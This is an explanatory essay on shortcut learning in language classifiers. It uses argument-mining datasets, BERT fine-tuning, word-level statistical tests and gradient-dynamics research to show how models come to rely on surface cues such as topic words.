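# Shortcut learning in language classifiers, with argument mining as the test case

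## What shortcut learning is and why argument mining is a good test

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model scores well on a benchmark by using features that happen to correlate with the right answers, then does badly on data where the correlation doesn't hold. In text classification, these features are often single words. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may give weight to a popular director's name, and one that looks for arguments in debates may give weight to the word "guns". Neither has much to do with the target construct, the property that the designers wanted the program to detect. Both are surface cues, which are features that a program can detect without making the intended judgement. Sentence length and the number of words that two sentences share are also surface cues.

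The usual illustration of shortcut learning is a horse named Hans, who answered arithmetic questions in Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could calculate. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was reacting to slight, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst had to change what Hans could see to discover this, because Hans would have kept getting the same kind of sums right under the usual conditions. *The Limits of Progress* (Feger, 2025), a dissertation on argument mining, retells the story as a warning about how researchers read benchmark scores.

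In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such cases from machine learning under one name and built a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures without it, performance fell to random guessing, because the network had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Feger redrew the example with circles in the top right corner and squares in the bottom left, all of the same colour and size. If the corners are swapped, a classifier that relies on position will label every circle a square.

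Position can substitute for shape here, and nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the better answer. A person would assume that shape matters, but that expectation comes from outside the data. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder test conditions. For text, a shortcut is a decision rule based on surface cues that works on the benchmark and fails when the cues no longer go with the labels. The term refers to the model's rule, not to the cues in the text. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that the target construct does not explain.

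### From a language model to a classifier

Most of the evidence on argument mining comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and from its close relatives. BERT is a transformer, which splits a text into words or pieces of words, represents each piece as a list of numbers (a vector), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector using information from all the others. The vector for "since" therefore differs between "since Monday" and "since it is raining". Google pretrained BERT to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. With about 110 million parameters, BERT is far smaller than current chat models, but fine-tuned models of its family set the standard in argument mining until larger ones came into use around 2024.

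Fine-tuning is further training of such a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. In the set-up that Feger describes, a special marker stands in front of the sentence, and the vector *h* that the last layer produces for this marker serves as a summary of the whole sentence. A new output layer turns *h* into one score *z* per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

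p(argument | h) = exp(z_arg) / (exp(z_arg) + exp(z_non))

Training then compares this probability with the label that human annotators gave the sentence. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log p(correct label). It is 0.11 if the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1. An optimisation procedure adjusts the output layer and BERT's weights together, in small steps, to lower the average penalty. This calculation does not include the annotators' reasons for choosing a label. If sentences containing the word "guns" are more likely to be labelled "argument" in the training data, then giving weight to "guns" lowers the penalty, just as giving weight to a well-formed inference would.

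### Why a random split does not help

Researchers usually test whether a classifier works on unseen sentences by shuffling the labelled data and splitting it, for example into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. Because the sentences are assigned at random, all the parts follow the same distribution. Statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This kind of split detects memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training sentences would fail on the test part.

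A random split into training and test sets does not catch a shortcut. Suppose that a cue agrees with the label in 95% of a dataset's sentences. Shuffling preserves that proportion in every part of the split, apart from sampling noise. A rule that uses only the cue will then score about 95% in both training and testing, so the classifier will appear to generalise well to new sentences. With the circles and squares, the agreement is perfect, so the position rule and the shape rule get identical scores on every random split. Cross-validation, in which each portion of the data takes a turn as the test set, misses shortcuts for the same reason.

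Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules solve their toy dataset: shape, location, and a count of the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Telling the rules apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data collected or labelled differently from the training data. The pixel-counting rule fails when the sizes of the objects are randomised, and the location rule fails when the objects are moved. Each test exposes only the cues it disturbs, so a model that passes one may still depend on a cue that nobody thought of.

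### Reading the scores

Studies of argument mining mostly report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. For example, a classifier might correctly label 80 of 100 arguments and 60 of 100 non-arguments. It then applies the label "argument" 120 times, 80 of them correctly. Its precision for that label, the share of those predictions that are right, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of the real arguments that it found, is 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.73. For the label "non-argument", precision is 60/80, recall is 60/100, and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the average of 0.73 and 0.67, or 0.70.

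On balanced data like these, random guessing yields a macro F1 of about 0.5. Giving every sentence the same label yields 0.33, because one label gets an F1 of 0.67 and the other gets zero. A score of 0.55 is therefore poor, only slightly better than guessing. Some studies use three labels (argument for, argument against, no argument). If these are equally frequent, random guessing yields only about 0.33.

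Averaging over the labels matters most when one label is rare. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025), which compares 17 datasets, lists a Wikipedia corpus with 1,546 arguments and 85,417 other sentences. A program that always answered "non-argument" would be right on 98% of that corpus, but its macro F1 would be just under 0.50.

### What argument mining asks of a model

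Argument mining is the automatic identification of arguments and their structure in ordinary text. An argument is usually described as having a claim, or conclusion, which is the point the author wants to establish, and one or more premises, which are the reasons offered for it. A full system first finds the stretches of text that belong to arguments, then sorts them into claims and premises, and finally identifies which premise supports which claim. Research on shortcuts concentrates on a simpler task that the rest depends on, which is deciding whether a single sentence is an argument.

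In the datasets, annotators labelled "We chose MySQL over PostgreSQL primarily because it scales better and has embedded replication" as an argument. They labelled a sentence reporting that the Mo Ibrahim Prize was first established in 2007 as a non-argument. The labels differ because one part of the first sentence gives a reason for the other, which no part of the second sentence does. The topics of the sentences have little to do with the difference.

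Feger and colleagues illustrate the structure of an argument with the pattern "X should Y, because Z". "Students should study, because it improves grades" fits it, and so does "We should reduce plastic use, because it minimizes ocean pollution". The subject can change completely and the result is still an argument, which makes argument mining a good task for detecting shortcuts. In sentiment analysis, a word like "delicious" is part of what makes a review positive, so it is hard to say when a classifier is wrong to rely on vocabulary. But whether a text is an argument is supposed to depend on how its statements are connected, not on their subject, so a classifier whose predictions depend on the subject is clearly not detecting what it is meant to detect. Researchers can also test classifiers across subjects, since one that has learned to recognise arguments in debates about school uniforms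 should recognise them in debates about nuclear energy.

The existing datasets only approximate this ideal. Whether a sentence works as an argument can depend on the conversation around it, which is unavailable to a classifier that processes one sentence at a time. The datasets also differ in what they count as an argument. In some, a claim is enough. For example, one corpus of scientific abstracts includes the recommendation that "the treatment should be surgery, clinical follow-up, and counseling" as an argument, although the sentence gives no reason for it. In the UKP corpus, which has about 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, annotators were supposed to count a claim as an argument only if it came with some evidence or reasoning.

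The label also sometimes depends partly on the topic. *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining* (Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard, 2021), which works mainly with the UKP corpus, explains that the corpus's labels do not depend strictly on the topic, but that an argument must still clearly support or oppose it. A word like "reactor" therefore carries some legitimate information about whether a sentence is relevant to nuclear energy, but that does not mean the word should count towards an argument when the sentence merely describes a reactor.

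### Which cues count as spurious

Jakobsen and colleagues call the link between a word and a label spurious if one cannot expect the word to be a determining factor for assigning the label. In debates about the minimum wage, "living wages" and "jobs" often appear in arguments on both sides, so they predict that a sentence is an argument, even though a sentence can mention jobs without arguing anything. Jakobsen and colleagues name "if" and "because" as words that one can reasonably expect to matter. They took the definition from Wang and Culotta's *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020). Its standard example is the name Spielberg, which is associated with favourable film reviews but does not itself express approval.

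Jakobsen and colleagues allow for a grey zone between the clear cases, and for arguments that zone is wide. The word "because" often signals an argument, but it is also a surface cue that a program can find without judging anything. A classifier that labelled every sentence containing it an argument would be taking a shortcut, and would mislabel "The match ended early because it rained", which explains an event without arguing for a position. Other discourse markers, the words and phrases that signal how statements relate, have more than one meaning. "Since", for example, may introduce a reason or a date.

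Many arguments contain no marker. "School uniforms are a waste of money: children outgrow them within a year" gives a reason, but a reader can recognise it only by understanding what outgrowing clothes has to do with money. The evidence for that connection is in the content words (the nouns, verbs and adjectives that carry the subject matter), not in function words such as "the", "if" and "against". Feger and colleagues did not separate these implicit arguments from explicit ones. They assumed, based on their data, that implicit arguments are rare, and conceded that such arguments are likely to depend on topical and content cues.

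Some content words also express an evaluation, as when someone calls the death penalty "murder" or school uniforms "uncomfortable". Jakobsen and colleagues, who give these examples, class such words as stance words and do not regard them as spurious when the task is to distinguish supporting arguments from opposing ones. They also found that a few ordinary verbs common to all eight UKP topics, such as "said" and "found", have an argumentative use, because writers use them to cite sources in support of a claim. Treating every noun, verb and adjective as suspect will therefore overstate the problem somewhat.

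Matt Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in a language-understanding task, every simple correlation between one word and a label is spurious, because context can reverse any word's contribution. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both words may be correlated with positive reviews, but changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" can reverse it.

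Eisenstein works out the objection in a toy grammar. Reviews are about pizza or sushi, and a share (1 + α)/2 of the pizza reviews is positive, where α is between −1 and 1. At α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label well even though it has no influence on it. Among reviewers with other tastes, α could have the opposite sign. A word can also influence the label without being correlated with it. If half of the positive reviews contain "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", then "delicious" occurs equally often under both labels and predicts nothing by itself. Yet swapping it for "disappointing" always flips the label. Identifying spurious correlations therefore requires knowledge of the task as well as word counts.

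Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe features using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it with something else that fits the context would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label it is associated with. A director's name in a film review is low on both, and a good model should ignore it. When the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, removing the word "not" often changes the right answer, so even an ideal reader has to use it, but its presence alone does not determine the answer. They argue that depending on such a word is a fault only when the model neglects the other words that the judgement requires.

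Topic nouns in arguments resemble the director's name. Replacing "plastic" with "water" in the sentence about ocean pollution may make the argument silly, but it is still an argument. "Because" is more like "not", since changing it can remove the argument, though it doesn't always. If "although" replaces it in "Students should study, because it improves grades", the second half no longer supports the first, but if a full stop replaces it, most readers will still infer the link. Heavy reliance on "guns" or "marijuana" is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, whereas reliance on "because" is evidence of one only if the model's prediction doesn't depend on what the word connects. Joshi and colleagues admit that their formal measure, which counts a feature as spurious to the degree that it is not sufficient for the label, would make nearly every word spurious if read strictly.

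### Present, sufficient, used

"The model takes a shortcut" can mean several things, even when everyone agrees that a cue is spurious. It can mean that the cue correlates with the labels in the data. It can mean that a rule using only the cue would do about as well on the benchmark as the full model. Or it can mean that a particular trained model uses the cue, so its predictions change when the cue changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Geirhos and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the way a model combines features into a decision rule.

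Their stars and moons example shows that a cue can be present in the data and sufficient for the task without the model using it. The number of white pixels was such a cue, but the network relied on location. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures could not have used location, even though it was available, because its design makes it look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. A model can also use a cue that is far from sufficient. For example, a classifier may give a little weight to "guns" but base most of its score on other features, in which case the harm may be limited to a few sentences about guns.

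Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Counting words under each label establishes presence. To establish sufficiency, researchers can train a model on the cue alone, or on sentences with everything else removed, and compare its score with that of a model trained on whole sentences. But a high score does not show how the model trained on whole sentences reaches its answers, because the cue-only model had nothing else to learn from. To establish use, researchers have to keep the trained model unchanged and alter the cue in its input, much as Pfungst kept the same horse but blocked its view of the questioner.

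Published statements often merge the claim that a shortcut works on a dataset with the claim that a model uses it. Geirhos and colleagues write that, on one dataset of arguments, BERT learned that detecting the word "not" was enough to perform above chance. We can confirm that looking for "not" beats chance by examining the dataset alone, but we need an experiment on BERT to show that it follows such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend a principle of caution adapted from animal psychology, that we should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain its behaviour. Evidence that a shortcut could produce the benchmark score is enough to invoke this principle, because the score is then no longer proof of the ability. The model may still have the ability, but the benchmark cannot show whether it does.

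## Surface cues in the datasets

Researchers can look for surface cues before training a model by counting words and comparing sentences in the labelled data. Feger and colleagues made the first large-scale comparison of this kind for argument mining. They started with 52 papers published between 2008 and 2024, each with a dataset. They kept datasets that had sentence-level labels, separated arguments from non-arguments, and were complete enough for them to rebuild. After they also removed older versions and subsets of other datasets, 28 remained.

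Eleven of the 28 were too small. Feger and colleagues wanted at least 500 training sentences and 150 evaluation sentences for each label, which ruled out, for example, a corpus of peer reviews with 6,729 arguments but only 242 non-arguments. They put the remaining 17 datasets, all in English, at about 345,000 sentences, although the sizes they list for the separate datasets add up to about 334,000. Fewer than a quarter of the sentences are arguments. Nine of the 17 show the range:

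| Dataset | Genre | Definition of an argument | Arguments | Non-arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | Encyclopedia (Wikipedia) | Claim | 1,546 | 85,417 |
| IAM | Mixed websites | Claim | 4,808 | 61,715 |
| ABSTRCT | Academic (medical abstracts) | Claim | 1,308 | 7,323 |
| USELEC | Spoken debate (US presidential elections) | Claim | 13,905 | 15,188 |
| WEBIS | Online debate | Argumentative text, role unspecified | 10,804 | 5,543 |
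| AFS | Online debate | Conclusion | 5,150 | 1,036 |
| UKP | Mixed sources | Evidence or reasoning for or against a topic | 11,126 | 13,978 |
| TACO | Twitter debate | Inference, such as a claim or conclusion | 864 | 868 |
| AEC | Online debate | Marker phrase | 4,001 | 1,374 |

Eleven of the 17 datasets have claim-based definitions, but their creators variously took a claim to be any argumentative statement, a conclusion, or a stance on a topic. The share of arguments also ranges from 2% in CE to 83% in AFS. If someone pooled the datasets without balancing the labels, any word typical of Wikipedia would predict "non-argument", even when the sentence was an argument. Feger and colleagues avoided this by drawing 850 sentences of each label from every dataset.

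### Similar sentences, different words

Feger and colleagues described the sentences with 24 features: length, the share of function words, the share of distinct words, readability, the predictability of the wording, two sentiment scores, and counts for 17 parts of speech. Arguments and non-arguments are nearly alike on these features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the same items in the same order, is at least 0.97 between arguments and non-arguments and at least 0.68 between datasets. Arguments average 24 words, compared with 20 for non-arguments, and are slightly harder to read.

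A high correlation was almost certain, though, if it was computed from the averages of the raw features, because nearly any English text would put these features in much the same order. The readability score averages about 63, sentence length 21 words, and the number of nouns five, while most other parts of speech average below two. The averages themselves are more informative, and they suggest that sentence length would help a classifier only modestly. None of the 24 features records which discourse marker a sentence contains or what the marker connects, so arguments could still have a distinctive structure that these features don't capture.

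The vocabularies differ much more. Feger and colleagues compared them using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two vocabularies share divided by the number of words that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one dataset contains only the words "guns", "crime", "police", "law" and "safety", and another contains only "reactor", "energy", "waste", "law" and "safety". They share two of the eight distinct words, so their similarity is 2/8, or 25%. Two identical vocabularies would score 100%.

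Feger reports an overlap between datasets of more than 73% for function words, including discourse markers. For whole vocabularies, the overlap is 7–36% among the 17 selected datasets. An appendix gives a wider range of 3–36%, with an average of 19%, because it covers all 28 datasets that passed the earlier checks. The pairs below 7% must therefore include at least one of the eleven small datasets that were not selected. The average for content words alone is also 19%. The two averages can be this close because function words make up about half of running text but only a small part of a vocabulary of thousands of words.

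Some of this separation would appear between any two collections of text. Many words occur only once in a corpus, so even two random halves of it would fall well short of 100% similarity. Differences in size also lower the score. A dataset with 2,000 distinct words would have a similarity of 10% with one that had all of those and 18,000 more. The datasets here range from about 1,700 tweets to almost 87,000 Wikipedia sentences.

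Feger also passed sentences from the 28 datasets through MiniLM, a small relative of BERT that turns a sentence into a vector, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The points mostly cluster by dataset, even within a genre. These differences between datasets may help explain why a classifier trained on one dataset does badly on another. But they don't by themselves create a shortcut within a dataset, since a word that marks a sentence as coming from UKP doesn't help the classifier decide whether the sentence is an argument.

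For a classifier to use content words as a shortcut, the vocabularies of arguments and non-arguments have to differ. Feger and colleagues report that they do, with an overlap in content words between the labels that is below 48% and averages 19%. This comparison is relevant, but words that occur only once lower the overlap, because they can appear under only one label. Jaccard similarity gives such a word as much weight as one that occurs in a thousand sentences.

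### How words become tied to labels

Some links between surface cues and labels come from the choice of source. On the website iDebate, users label passages as an introduction to a topic or as a point for or against. WEBIS relabels the points as "argumentative" and the introductions as "non-argumentative". Introductions tend to contain names, dates and definitions, as in the WEBIS sentence about the founding of the Mo Ibrahim Prize. A classifier can learn to treat such details as signs of a non-argument, even though people also cite dates when they argue.

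The choice of topics can also create surface cues. IAM covers 123 topics, but AFS covers only three, among them gay marriage and the death penalty. With so few topics, the same nouns recur in a large share of the sentences. If the sampled pages contain more arguing about one topic than another, that topic's nouns will predict the label.

Annotators add associations of their own, especially when they write the text. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, crowdworkers wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "nobody", "cat" and "sleeping" became associated with contradiction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradiction in such crowdsourced data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions. In argument mining, "not" is a similar cue in a dataset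 of warrants, the unstated assumptions that link a reason to a claim.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model all such influences as selective rejection. Imagine a pool in which half of the sentences containing "guns" are arguments. A collector draws sentences from it, but throws back a non-argument about guns with probability r and draws again. Of the sentences with "guns" that survive, the share of arguments is

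0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the collector rejects one in three of these non-arguments, the share of arguments rises from 50% to 60%. Collecting more sentences in the same way leaves it at 60% and only makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use this model because its outcome resembles biases found in existing datasets; they don't suggest that people work this way. The model also shows why hiring more annotators only partly helps. Their personal habits may average out, but habits from shared instructions or a shared culture will not.

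### AEC, where the cue is the label

The extreme case is AEC, which Swanson, Ecker and Walker (2015), in *Argument Mining*, built to test the hypothesis that people in online debates mark their better arguments with cues such as "if" and "but". From 109,074 posts about gay marriage, gun control, the death penalty and evolution, they sampled 5,374 sentences, aiming for roughly equal numbers with "but", "if", "so", "first" and no such connective. For each sentence, seven crowdworkers ticked a box if it expressed an argument and rated how easy the argument was to interpret on a scale from 0 to 1. UC Santa Cruz's download page, *Argument Extraction Corpus*, also describes the annotations as ratings of argument quality.

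Feger and colleagues needed a yes-or-no label for each sentence in AEC, and they describe the labels as based on five phrases: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". They count 4,001 arguments and 1,374 non-arguments, close to the 3,987 sentences with a connective and 1,387 without one that Swanson and colleagues sampled. The labels therefore seem to record whether a sentence contains one of the phrases, rather than what the crowdworkers thought of it. Under such a rule, deleting "but" from "But most murders are committed with guns" would change it from an argument to a non-argument.

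The ratings show that the phrases have little to do with the target construct. On average, sentences with "if" scored 0.11 higher than sentences without a connective, and those with "but" or "so" scored only 0.04 higher. "First" made no significant difference. A program that searched for the five phrases would get nearly every AEC label right but would be poor at predicting which sentences people considered clear arguments.

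The sampling also tied content words to the ratings. For evolution and the death penalty, Swanson and colleagues kept only sentences containing a word strongly associated with a debate topic. This word filter and a minimum length together removed 87% of the sentences about evolution and 40% of those about the death penalty. The average rating was 0.58 for evolution and 0.62 for the death penalty, but 0.48 for both gun control and gay marriage, which they had filtered by length alone. They attribute the difference to the word filter. A model trained on all four topics could therefore improve its predictions by rating sentences higher when they contain words about evolution.

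### Testing a single word

Comparing whole vocabularies does not identify the words that predict a label. For that, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of sentences that contain the word, p is the share of them that are arguments, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word were unrelated to the label. In balanced data, p₀ is 0.5. Suppose a word occurs in 400 sentences and 240 of them are arguments. Then p is 0.6, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z is 0.1/0.025 = 4. Chance alone would produce a value this high about three times in 100,000.

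A z of 4 is weaker evidence when a dataset has thousands of words to test. Gardner and colleagues tested some 28,000 in SNLI, and if none of those words were related to the label, we should still expect about one to reach 4 by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, dividing the error rate they would accept, 0.01, by the number of words. This raises the threshold to a z of about 4.96, which the word in the example would miss. With the same 60% share, it would need to occur in about 615 sentences to pass.

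The more common a word is, the smaller the share of its sentences that must be arguments for it to pass. At a threshold of 4.96, a word found in 50 sentences has to appear in arguments 85% of the time, while a word found in 10,000 sentences needs only 52.5%. A large z is therefore strong evidence that a link exists, but the link may be too weak to be of much use to a classifier. Larger datasets will also yield longer lists of suspicious words, even if they were built no less carefully, so comparing the length of the list for CE with that for TACO would be misleading. The calculation also assumes that sentences are independent. Sentences from one essay share an author and a topic, so the evidence is weaker than z indicates.

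Gardner and colleagues found many more words associated with particular labels in SNLI than earlier researchers had. Those researchers had mostly ranked words by how strongly they favoured a label, without a principled way to account for how often the words occurred, so they picked out striking cases like "nobody". The new test also flagged ordinary words that favour a label slightly but reliably, including "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "there" and "near" for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other.

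### Whether every correlated word is suspect

Gardner and colleagues consider all of these words a problem because they think context can reverse what any word contributes. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so with two labels p(label | word) is 0.5 for every word. They argue that language understanding should be such a task. They accept that the link between "amazing" and favourable reviews is useful to anyone who just wants to sort reviews, but they object to treating the resulting score as a measure of understanding.

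Eisenstein replies that almost no realistic dataset could meet this standard. For no word to predict the label in his toy grammar of restaurant reviews, the foods must be equally popular, and negation must be exactly as common as its absence in both positive and negative reviews. These conditions fail even without any bias if people who like their food tend to call it "delicious" more often than "not disappointing". A larger grammar adds more conditions of this kind. Eisenstein concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation is not sufficient, because the label must also stay the same when the word changes. Joshi and colleagues add that in language tasks, correlated words that affect the label are more common than those that don't.

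Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model but deny that balancing the words will solve the problem. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so every z is zero. A model can still memorise the pairs and then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well would only move the problem to longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text no longer predicts the label, so a model can't learn the task from it.

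Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, for example, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation can reasonably assume this. Removing every such regularity from the training data would deprive a model of reasonable defaults. They grant, however, that partial balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation.

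The disagreement makes little practical difference for topic nouns in argument mining, since "guns" is suspect on either view. It matters more for "because", which Gardner and colleagues would want balanced like any other word, while on Eisenstein's view its correlation with the label may reflect a real effect on the label. The z-test cannot be used to settle this, since "guns" and "because" could get the same score. The objection about pairs also applies, because a dataset could be balanced for "death" and for "penalty", and "death penalty" could still be a cue.

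These statistics show that the data contain cues, but not that a trained classifier uses them. So Feger and colleagues write that the differences in content could give models a "shortcut opportunity".

To check whether models use the words that their test flags, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment (one sentence following from the other), 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 points for neutral. In a similar model trained on a far smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The flagged words can evidently sway a model's output, though Gardner and colleagues caution that a model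 may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

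## Why training favours surface cues

Word counts show that the datasets contain cues, but in most of them a better rule, looking for a reason that supports a claim, would also work. Cross-entropy does not depend on why a label is correct, so training can settle on a cue that is as reliable as the better rule. A small example shows why training can favour a less reliable cue.

### A worked example

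Logistic regression is a very simple classifier that uses the same penalty as BERT, and it does roughly the job of BERT's output layer alone. Suppose each sentence has a label y, which is +1 for an argument and −1 for a non-argument, and two features. The structural feature x₂ has size 1 and always agrees with the label. The surface feature x₁ has size 3, so it is either +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. The classifier computes

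z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts "argument" when z is positive. The penalty for one sentence is log(1 + exp(−yz)), and both weights start at zero.

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The pull on weight wⱼ is the average over all sentences of

q · y · xⱼ, with q = 1 / (1 + exp(yz))

where q is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. At the start, q is 0.5 for every sentence. The pull on the surface weight is therefore 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2, and the pull on the structural weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

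After one step of size 1, the weights are 1.2 and 0.5. The surface feature now contributes 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 to the output and the structural feature contributes 0.5, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. A larger feature gets a larger weight update, and each unit of its weight also changes the output more. When the two features conflict, the output follows the surface feature, so the classifier gets 10% of the sentences wrong, whereas the structural feature alone would have classified every sentence correctly.

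That first step also changes the later pulls. For the 90% of sentences on which the features agree, q drops from 0.5 to 0.016, so these sentences barely affect the weights any more. The pull on the structural weight falls from 0.5 to 0.11, and 87% of what is left comes from the counterexamples, the sentences in which the cue points to the wrong label. The same counterexamples now pull the surface weight down:

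| Steps of size 1 | Surface contribution | Structural contribution | Output when they conflict (positive is correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.50 | −3.10 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 0.73 | −1.57 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 0.98 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 6.38 | 5.28 |

The classifier learns the better rule at the tenth step, and only because of the counterexamples. If the cue agreed with the label every time, the first pulls would be 1.5 on the surface weight and 0.5 on the structural weight, and the surface feature would contribute nine times as much as the structural one. Further training would never change that ratio, because the two features would agree in every sentence. The pull on the structural weight would fall to 0.007 after one step.

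### Why the correction can fail

The recovery in the table fits a general result. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear rule can separate the data perfectly, logistic regression converges, very slowly, to the max-margin solution, the rule that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary. In the worked example, that solution uses the structural feature alone. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, link this slowness to spurious correlations. When a cue is almost always right, the classifier learns to rely on it early, the gradients then shrink, and undoing that reliance takes exponentially long. To check that frequency alone has this effect, they duplicated some images in a dataset so that an irrelevant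 channel became correlated with the label. Networks trained on the modified dataset relied more on that channel.

A classifier with enough spare features may never make the correction. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, studied a linear task much like the worked example, in which one feature is perfectly reliable and a shortcut is larger but less reliable. Their model used the shortcut for most of the training examples and overfitted the rest, in effect memorising them. Its training loss fell to about one billionth, so training had not stopped early, yet it scored below 50% on test data in which the shortcut was reversed. They show that this failure was caused by the preference for a large margin, the same preference that corrects the classifier in the table. A large shortcut is an efficient way to get a wide margin on most examples if the model can fit the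 exceptions by other means, and BERT has more than enough parameters to do so.

### Simple features and starved gradients

In these linear cases, a feature's size gives it the advantage, but its complexity matters too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The simplest feature in the paper needs one piece, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. In the complex features, the two labels occupy alternating bands, so a feature with seven bands needs six pieces.

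A network with one hidden layer, given one simple feature and one whose values fall into three bands, provably comes to rely almost exclusively on the simple one, even though each predicts the label perfectly. The proof covers training with hinge loss, which, unlike cross-entropy, falls to exactly zero once an example is correct by a set margin.

In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several complex, seven-band features could predict all of them. The networks scored about 95%. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were not using the complex features at all. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

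These results all come from data built for the purpose. The more realistic images in the study consist of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on such semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. Text lacks one too. Checking whether a sentence contains "guns" seems to take one cut, but nobody can count the cuts needed to decide whether one clause supports another.

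What happened to the structural weight after the first step is called gradient starvation. Tachet and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof assumes two labels, two features and a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its weights.

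They then tested ordinary networks on telling images of the digits 0–4 from images of 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training gave 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in testing. A network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling set by deliberate label errors. Colour was thus both easier to learn and more reliable in training, so even an ideal learner with no other information would have used it.

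Pezeshki and colleagues found better evidence for the mechanism when they changed the penalty. They added a penalty on very confident outputs, which keeps the gradients from vanishing, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour but also learned the shapes. They had tuned the strength of this penalty on the test condition, so the result shows that starvation was part of the problem, but not that the remedy would work without that tuning.

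Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every game in the book right, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. In their view, learning the arrows is harmless in itself.

### Predictivity and availability

In this theory, a feature's strength combines how reliable the feature is with how easy it is to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label. Availability is whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity warrants, such as the feature's size or the area it occupies in an image.

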